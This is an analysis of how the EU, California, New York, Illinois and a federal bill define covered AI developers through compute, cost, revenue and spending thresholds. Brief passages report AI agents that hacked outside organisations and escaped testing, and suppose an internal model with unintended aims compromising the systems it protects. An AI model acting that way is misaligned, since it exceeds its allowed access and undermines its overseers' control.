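| | Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers |

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 10^24 for reinforcement learning. It also uses 2 × 10^24 to generate private training examples, of which it keeps only the best tenth. All three amounts count in full, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer must notify. If it had trained on publicly accessible synthetic data instead, the total would be 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

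Suppose the examples came from a stronger model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The developer still counts only the 2 × 10^24 FLOP it spent generating them. This exception for parent models is understandable, because a developer that distils another company's model often can't know how much compute was used to train it, but it leaves most of the compute behind a distilled model's abilities out of the official total.

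Providers may use any estimation method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A reported total of 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore mean a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold. This margin matters only for models close to the threshold. Providers must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to less precise arithmetic does not reduce the count.

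The guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. A company that releases a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and keeps improving it could pass 10^25 a year later without starting a new model.

### When a company modifies someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model only if the extra training significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is extra training that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

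Take the hospital company from the first section, and suppose it fine-tunes the 405-billion-parameter model from the previous section, which took 15 trillion tokens and about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A third of this compute is 1.2 × 10^25. If the company fine-tunes all the parameters on 50 billion tokens of medical text, it uses:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about 1% of the amount that would make the company a provider. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so only the number of tokens matters, and the company would need to train on more than 5 trillion. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that would cost over $8 million.

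If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. The table applies the rule to several cases.

| Original compute | Line for the modifier | Compute of the modification | Result under the indicative test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
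| 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Not a provider |
| 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Unknown, but with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | Provider; total of 1.3 × 10^25, so presumed to have systemic risk |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | Not a provider, although the total is 1.1 × 10^25 |

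In the last case, training the finished model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, but neither company has to notify the Commission. The original developer stayed below the threshold, and the modifier added too little compute to become a provider.

If the model has no systemic risk, a modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties. The Commission reasons that the first developer could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

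The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because training on a given dataset takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would have been stricter on people who modify large models. But the fraction gives strange results for the largest models. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^26. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to modify it, ten times the amount that triggers the presumption for a new model, and still not meet the test. If the company could not estimate the original compute, its threshold would be fifty times lower.

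The one-third threshold also looks high because developers can now gain so much from post-training. In Epoch AI's example, post-training that used a tenth as much compute as pre-training made up for a tenfold cut in pre-training. A modifier with similar results would be well below the threshold. The Commission could still apply the underlying standard of significant change, but the modifier would have had little warning. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

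### No revenue test

Articles 51 and 52 apply regardless of a company's revenue, headcount or spending. A start-up with forty employees that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP faces the same presumption as Google, while a very rich company whose models are all small has only the basic duties. The Act covers models supplied "for payment or free of charge" in the course of a commercial activity, and its exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk. A company based outside the EU is covered if it puts the model on the EU market.

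The case for testing the model is that its usefulness to someone planning an attack does not depend on its developer's revenue. A revenue test might miss a future developer like DeepSeek that builds a capable model but earns little. Testing the model also avoids having to decide which affiliates' revenue to count.

The objection is that the duties cost a small company roughly as much as a large one. A start-up might raise the few million dollars needed for a training run just above the threshold and then struggle to pay for security specialists and outside evaluators. The maximum fine is also harder on small companies. It is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to every company with turnover below €500 million. A company with €10 million in turnover could be fined up to one and a half times its annual sales.

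As a partial concession, the Commission promised "particular consideration" for providers that had not placed a model with systemic risk on the market before August 2025. This may soften enforcement, but it is not an exemption, and a small company can't rely on it with much confidence. The model-based test is easiest to defend for notification and basic testing, which a small developer can afford and which give the Commission information it could not easily get otherwise. The test is harder to defend for the full set of duties, because a legislature could have kept the threshold and required less of small firms.

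### Practice up to December 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require changes or a recall, and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, changed neither these dates nor the compute threshold, which was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the version of Article 51 in force on 27 July 2026.

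The number of providers that have notified the European Commission is not publicly known. The Commission reports only that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and held technical discussions with them about assessing and reducing systemic risks. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no such list appears to be public. No designation or successful rebuttal is widely known either, though some may exist, since the Commission can handle these matters confidentially.

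The Code of Practice sets out ways to comply with these duties, but its signatories are a poor substitute for the list of models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. These signatories are companies, and a company may sign up to the commitments on systemic risk without having a model in the category.

The AI Office presumably has a working list of its own. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said some providers received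 no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission also declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU. A developer may have good reasons to keep its compute figures secret, but the name of a released model seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret. Without a list, outsiders cannot check whether the Commission has missed a model.

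Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over, and that what counts as "frontier" still depends partly on the companies' own criteria. This criticism is fair on compute, because the provider makes the first estimate, but less fair to the Act as a whole, which lets the Commission designate models, amend the threshold and add benchmarks. The Commission seems to have used these powers little so far.

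A more basic question is whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about this in October, when the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The difficulty is probably that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The guidelines do treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example if the company needs the model to provide a service to others. A model that escapes during a test fits neither description well, however much compute its developer used to train it.

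## Training cost and revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois

American state legislators took the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's executive order and added a financial test. California's first bill based this test on the cost of the training run, and its second based it on the company's revenue. New York and Illinois later adopted the revenue test almost word for word.

### SB 1047: compute and cost together

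State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered a model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) explained that the developer would assess the cost itself, using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company with its own data centres would have had to use that price too, even if its internal costs were lower.

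Which of the two tests was stricter depended on the price of compute. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26, so a model could meet the compute test and still cost too little for the bill to cover it. But the 50,000-chip run in the earlier example takes 120 million chip-hours, which cost more than $100 million at any price above about 83 cents an hour. Any realistic price is higher than that, so the bill would have covered the developer.

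The cost test would probably have mattered more as compute got cheaper. If the price of an operation halves, $100 million buys twice as many, so the law would no longer cover some larger models. Under a compute threshold alone, falling prices would bring more small companies under the law, because they could afford to train models above the threshold. The cost test would have protected start-ups from this, but it would also have exempted models that the law would have covered a few years earlier.

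Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation, according to Inside Global Tech. Weil and colleagues complained that the final draft had no way to update its thresholds, but this seems true only of the cost threshold.

SB 1047 had a lower threshold for companies that modified a covered model. In June 2024 it was 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, slightly less than a third of 10^26 and close to the fraction the European Commission chose a year later. A later version, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so this minimum would have made no difference at first. thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the law did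 not apply "at all" to companies below these thresholds, apart from some whistleblower protections and the rules for operators of very large computing clusters.

### The veto and the reply

Newsom's best-known objection to SB 1047 was that small models might be as dangerous as large ones. In his veto message, he also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a system, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it set strict rules even for a large system's "most basic functions". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes the message at length in its September analysis of SB 53.

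The first objection is a reason to cover more models, and the second is a reason to exempt harmless uses of large models, but a training-cost test does neither.

Supporters had answered part of this criticism before the veto. In June 2024, the Assembly committee argued that the bill's duties were "not onerous" and broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. It added that only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold, so start-ups had little to fear from a regulator. These points are a decent reply to the worry about innovation, but they don't address dangerous small models.

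Wiener's next bill, SB 53, came closer to addressing that point. An early draft would have regulated the largest developers first and required the state's attorney general to report to the legislature if poorly resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The report had to include a proposal for managing that risk, but the attorney general could not bring those developers under the law without new legislation.

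Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law kept the 10^26 threshold and added a test of company size, but it changed developers' duties much more. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a shutdown capability and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. This suggests that the governor could accept size as a rough guide to who should publish information, but not as a basis for stricter controls.

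### How SB 53 acquired its revenue test

In early July 2025, SB 53 defined a "large developer" by compute alone, as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. At a hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to add a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said in its July analysis that this would spare smaller start-ups, and noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its own proposal for a transparency law.

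The committee also cited the governor's working group, which had recommended compute as a first filter. This is a slightly odd use of the recommendation, because a revenue test adds no further scrutiny of the model and the group had cautioned against general tests of company size.

In September, Wiener raised the figure to $500 million. The committee's analysis that month lists the increase among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns, but doesn't explain why $500 million was chosen. The same amendments removed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations from the bill. Until then, a large developer had duties for all its foundation models, including small ones.

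The September amendments also created the two tiers. They reduced the number of companies with all the duties but increased the number with at least some. A company that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $300 million a year would have had all the duties under the July amendments, but has only the basic ones under the September version. A company with the same model and $50 million in revenue would have had no duties in July and has the basic ones under the September version.

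Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still objected. They wanted the bill to focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. They said SB 53 covered models only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue, which overlooks the bill's lower tier. DeepSeek is also a poor example because, by the estimate given earlier, it trained R1 with only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. SB 53 would not cover R1 at that level, regardless of DeepSeek's revenue.

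### The enacted test, clause by clause

The enacted law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a *foundation model* as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, the definition does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data.

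A *frontier developer* is a person, which in law includes a company, who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The law therefore applies from the start of a large training run, so a developer that plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations cannot wait until the halfway point to comply. The words "has trained" also suggest that a company remains a frontier developer after it stops training large models.

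It is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model counts as a frontier developer. The computing power counted for a model includes the original training run, so even a lightly fine-tuned copy could be a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used", so another company's training run probably does not count against the company doing the fine-tuning. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), discussing the same wording in New York's law, advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

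A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An *affiliate* is anyone who, directly or through intermediaries, controls the developer (such as a parent company), is controlled by it (a subsidiary), or is under common control with it (a sister company). An investor with a minority stake counts only if the stake gives it control, and the definition doesn't specify what percentage amounts to control.

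Because the law counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, a company knows its tier once it has added up that year's sales. The tier therefore lags behind growth. A company that had revenue of $300 million in 2026 is not a large frontier developer in 2027, even if it was selling at a rate of $700 million a year by December 2026.

### What each tier has to do

| Under SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
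| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model | ✓ | |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | ✓ | |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | ✓ | |
| Not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers | ✓ | |
| Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it every year | | ✓ |
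| Add summaries of risk assessments to each model's report | | ✓ |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | | ✓ |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | | ✓ |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | | ✓ |

The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most companies would publish all of this anyway to sell the model.

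The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. A company that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law.

California's civil penalty, shown in the last row of the table, applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with less revenue must still report a serious incident, but it does not face this fine if it fails to. New York's and Illinois's penalties have the same limit. The revenue test therefore determines which companies the attorney general can fine, as well as which ones must write a framework.

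### New York's switch from cost to revenue

New York's legislature started from training cost, as SB 1047 had. The March 2025 draft of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute. It also counted models distilled from a frontier model. A large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model costing over $5 million and spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. The $5 million condition could matter only for distilled models, since every other frontier model already had to cost more than $100 million.

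The draft also used the cost figure to set maximum fines. Each large developer had to report its total compute cost to the attorney general every year, along with an independent auditor's report. The maximum fine was 5% of that total for a first violation and 15% for later ones. A company that had spent $400 million on training could pay up to $20 million for a first violation. Tying the maximum fine to the reported cost gave developers a reason to keep their estimates low.

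Legislators simplified the March draft before they passed the bill. The New York State Senate's amended print of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, applied the $5 million minimum only to distilled models. It defined a large developer as any company that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models. It dropped the annual audit and the duty to submit the cost figure, and set fixed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. The audit and the $5 million test for developers, which Cooley attributes to the signed law, come from the March draft.

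Hochul signed the bill with these definitions on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she had opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with SB 53's text, nearly verbatim. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won back some stricter provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not the cost test.

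The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definitions of frontier model, frontier developer, large frontier developer and affiliate as SB 53. The amendments drop the cost test for models and the clause on distilled models, and lower the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

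New York's law still differs from California's SB 53. It applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, whereas SB 53 has no express territorial limit, as FPF's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. It also requires every large frontier developer to file a statement of its ownership and contacts, and to pay a share of the supervising office's costs.

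### Illinois adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test. Its main addition is that large frontier developers must pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

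The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an audit. A company whose revenue exceeds $500 million now faces a considerably larger burden than it would under SB 53 alone, so the exact threshold matters more than it did when California set it.

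California and Illinois define "frontier developer" slightly differently. California's law uses the words "has trained", while the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it stood before final passage, covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. A company that trained one frontier model in 2025 and then stopped training them is clearly a frontier developer in California, but it could argue that it is not one in Illinois. That argument would be fairly weak if the company still sold the model, because several of the Illinois duties concern models already in use.

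The table shows how the definitions changed.

| Version | Test for the model | Test for the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; or at least 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | None |
| SB 1047, later version | The same, but fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million | None |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | Over 10^26 | None |
| SB 53, amendments of 16 July 2025 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $100 million |
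| SB 53, enacted | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 draft | Over 10^26 and $100 million; or distilled from such a model | One frontier model over $5 million, and over $100 million in total |
| RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | The same, but distilled models must cost over $5 million | Over $100 million in total |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties |
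| SB 315 (Illinois) | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties |

### Why the three states converged

California acted first, after a long fight with the industry over the text of its law. New York Governor Kathy Hochul could adopt that text without repeating the fight. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that she presented the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled on those in California and New York.

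Pressure from Washington probably encouraged states to adopt identical definitions. President Trump had signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override them by statute. Critics often complain that state laws subject companies to conflicting rules. States with identical definitions can at least reply that a company has to work out only once whether it is covered.

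Developers also influenced this. Anthropic had suggested the original $100 million figure and supported SB 53, and its letter to the committee praised the bill for exempting smaller companies. Route Fifty attributes significant changes in SB 53 to "the wealthy and powerful AI developers". In New York, Gounardes accused technology and venture capital interests of trying to write their own safety laws, and Bores said that some in the industry had wanted SB 53 to be the upper limit for other states. Both politicians had just lost part of their bill, and their accounts do not show that any company asked for the revenue test in particular. But a developer that already had to comply with SB 53 had an obvious interest in other states copying it.

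Lawyers disagree about how much the states have harmonised their rules. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the shared template a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's description fits the definitions, but the duties are a patchwork, since a large frontier developer has to deal with three agencies, two deadlines for reporting incidents, and an audit in only one state.

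### Cost and revenue compared

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 directed the attorney general to prefer definitions that were simple, that outsiders could verify, and that a company could apply before it started training. These criteria are also useful for comparing the three states' tests.

Revenue is a practical test because a company knows last year's figure before it begins a training run and already calculates it for its accounts and tax returns. Listed companies publish their revenue. A private company may not, but a state can compare what the company tells one agency with what it has told its auditors and the tax authorities. People can disagree about which sales to count, but there is much less room for disagreement than over the market value of a training run.

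Compute cost is harder to check. Under both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, the developer assessed its own cost, and the law required only that the assessment be reasonable. *RTFB*, a commentary on the RAISE Act, called this definition "as clear and generous as one could hope", but the price a developer chose for chip time could determine whether it was covered. A training run that takes 60 million chip-hours costs $96 million at $1.60 an hour, which would exempt the developer, and $108 million at $1.80, which would not. Both prices fall within the range that Denain and Wu used for a single type of chip. The signed RAISE Act referred to average published prices, which would have narrowed the choice somewhat, but by then the developer no longer had to submit the figure to anyone.

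Cost is more closely related to danger than revenue is, because a more expensive training run usually produces a more capable model. But cost is roughly compute multiplied by a price, and all these laws already have compute thresholds, so a cost test mostly measures the same thing again. A test of total spending across several models adds a little more, since it can identify a company that trains one large model after another.

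Revenue adds information beyond training cost, but mainly about the company. A firm with $500 million in sales can afford security specialists and an auditor. It may also have more customers, so a flaw in its model would affect more people. Neither fact shows that the model is dangerous, and a start-up with the same model and hardly any sales could do as much harm. The New York sponsors preferred a training-cost test mainly for this reason and because of Chinese developers' lower revenue.

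Gross revenue also includes money unrelated to AI. Two laboratories could each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earn $40 million a year from it, but face different rules. If one is independent and the other belongs to a car manufacturer with $30 billion in sales, only the second is a large frontier developer that has to publish a framework and pay for audits. If the manufacturer sold that laboratory to its employees, the laboratory would leave the upper tier, although its model would be just as dangerous.

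There are still two good reasons to count the parent's revenue. The parent can pay for safety work that an independent laboratory could not afford. Also, without the affiliate rule, any large company could avoid the revenue test by putting its AI research into a subsidiary with no sales.

Revenue is therefore the better test for deciding which frontier developers should do more paperwork and pay for outside checks, which is all these states use it for. It would be a poor way to decide which models need safeguards. The arrangement is weakest where the two purposes overlap, as with incident reports. A state needs to know about a serious incident whatever the developer earns, and a modest fine for small developers that fail to report would have cost nothing to those that do.

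### Which companies consider themselves covered

SB 53 does not require a company to declare that it is a frontier developer, and published safety frameworks are an imperfect guide to which companies qualify. In its letter of support, reprinted by the committee, Anthropic described SB 53 as governing systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic", so it plainly expected to be covered. It also named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar safety policies. All four had adopted these policies voluntarily before the law existed, so having one does not show that a company has passed the threshold of 10^26 operations.

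Outside estimates of compute do not establish which companies are covered. The Epoch AI data that CSIS cited for May 2026 had no Anthropic model above 10^26, even though Anthropic had told California's legislature that the law would apply to companies like itself. In Illinois, the Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* describes the companies covered by SB 315 as those developing models "such as ChatGPT and Claude", which points to OpenAI and Anthropic but does not identify any others.

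New York should give a better indication in 2027 of which companies qualify as large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state's new office must publish a list of those that have filed disclosure statements. A company that fails to file when required can be fined $1,000 a day. Because New York and California use the same definitions, the list will also be a good indication of which companies belong in California's upper tier. It will not include frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, which do not have to file.

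## Tests based on spending on AI development

The state laws measure a company's size by its revenue, so a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on research before it has anything to sell stays in their lower tier. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 measure spending on AI development, either instead of revenue or alongside it. The most detailed is the federal FRONTIER Act. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published a year earlier, gives the fullest argument for the approach.

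Ball worked on the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI laws to use an entity-based test, which looks at features of the company rather than any one model. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company operates, that individual models are a poor target for regulation, and that spending identifies the right companies better than training compute does.

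### Risk from the whole company

A law that only sets rules for models would miss some security failures at the companies that develop them. For example, a developer could discover a much better training method and guard it so badly that a foreign government steals it. The developer's own models might all be harmless, but the foreign government could then build dangerous ones. A developer could also stop vetting new staff, and one of them could sabotage the systems that monitor its models.

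Two models can also create a risk together that neither poses alone. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a very capable autonomous agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model with some. The weaker model might fall below any threshold, but combining it with the agent could be dangerous.

Internal use raises similar problems. A developer might keep its best model to itself and use it to trade on financial markets, train new models or detect intruders. If that model has aims its developer did not intend, it could compromise every system it helps to build or protect.

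Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve products one at a time, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A widely used AI system seems closer to a bank's product, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring for new attacks.

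### Why models are awkward units

A law that requires a report on each new model has to define what counts as a new model. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and change the software around them, often in small steps. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it trains, stores or runs. The company would also report major decisions likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

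It can also be unclear how to count training compute, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a developer restarts a failed training run from an earlier checkpoint, or whether all the compute used to run a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to find a more efficient design, then use that design to train a powerful successor below the threshold.

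Ball and Ramakrishnan feared that jurisdictions would answer such questions differently, and to some extent they have. The EU and California, for example, have different rules on synthetic data.

They also point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A test based on spending would have covered OpenAI whatever the size of its latest model.

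### Why spending might identify the right companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. This means developing models trained on extensive, diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of typical human cognition. They present both the figure and the wording as illustrations, and a legislature could instead count only spending on compute.

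By one estimate, five to ten American firms were building frontier systems in 2025. The list of these firms changes more slowly than the list of best models, and legislators without technical training can follow it more easily. A high spending threshold would also exempt start-ups and let regulators concentrate their limited expertise on a few companies.

Spending also includes work outside the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that this work uses most of a company's research compute. A threshold on a single model's compute leaves out most of this work, including experiments that might produce the next important method.

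The first two parts of the argument are convincing, but they mainly support duties that apply to the whole company, which don't require a spending test. A law could cover every company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and regulate its staff vetting, security and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53 already does some of it. The case for using spending to decide which companies are covered therefore depends on whether spending identifies the right ones.

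### Cheap models and shared costs

A spending test misses a dangerous model that a company builds cheaply. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $1 billion buys about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. A company that puts a tenth of a $1 billion budget into its final run could train a model with about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so at that ratio the spending test and the American compute threshold cover similar companies. A company that learns from others' experiments and puts half its budget into the final run could train a model five times larger without spending any more. (Salaries would reduce both figures.)

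Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. They write that an entity-based law may no longer be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think it would still be necessary, because the largest developers would create distinctive risks and governments would need to learn about them early. For the cheaper models, they suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, but admit that they have no very good answer. This is a reasonable defence of the spending test as a source of early warning, but it leaves dangerous models that are cheap to develop uncovered.

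Spending can also be hard to attribute. A company might spread its research over several subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks, for instance with common-control tests in banking, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers.

That reply is weaker on what the money was for than on who spent it. A company may use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers, and an engineer may divide the week between a general-purpose model and a search engine. The sample wording counts only work on broadly capable models, so someone has to decide how much of these shared costs to include. A draft statute by Ball also defines "frontier AI research and development" partly by what an activity is intended to do, which leaves much the same problem.

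### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act combines a compute threshold with tests of revenue and spending. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the work on the bill. It sorts companies into tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Model test | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
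| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Same | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Same | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The bill applies its compute test first, so a company could spend $5 billion a year on AI and have no duties under it if the company had never started training a model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test would cover that company. The bill counts compute much as SB 53 does, and likewise covers a developer from the start of the training run.

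The revenue and spending thresholds are three-year totals, so they are lower per year than they first appear. The large tier requires average spending of about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure, and average revenue of about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the states' $500 million. Whether a company qualifies for this tier will usually depend on its spending.

The exception is a laboratory that has sold nothing, which stays in the lowest tier even if it has spent $3 billion in three years. That is odd for a test based on spending, because a revenue test misses exactly this kind of company. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives no reason for the revenue condition. The sponsors may have wanted to spare non-profit and academic projects, though few of those spend a billion dollars on AI.

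Both figures include affiliates, but the bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a parent company that owns the developer directly. The state laws count direct and indirect control, and the bill's sponsors presumably meant to do the same.

### Recalculation every month

On the first day of each month, a company adds up its revenue and its spending for the previous 36 months. Suppose a developer with enough revenue starts work in January 2026 and spends $10 million a month that year, $30 million a month in 2027 and $80 million a month in 2028. Its total spending is $960 million on 1 July 2028 and $1.04 billion on 1 August, when it becomes a large frontier developer. If the act has been in force for over a year by then, the company has 90 days, until 30 October, to publish its safety framework.

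A calendar-year test could cover a company sooner or later than this, depending on when the company spent the money. Under a rule that counted only the previous year's spending, with the bill's average of $333 million as the threshold, the same company's $360 million in 2027 would bring it under the rule on 1 January 2028, seven months earlier, because its low spending in the first year would not count. But a company with enough revenue that started work in January 2028 and spent $200 million a month would enter the bill's large tier on 1 June 2028, while the annual rule would not cover it until 1 January 2029.

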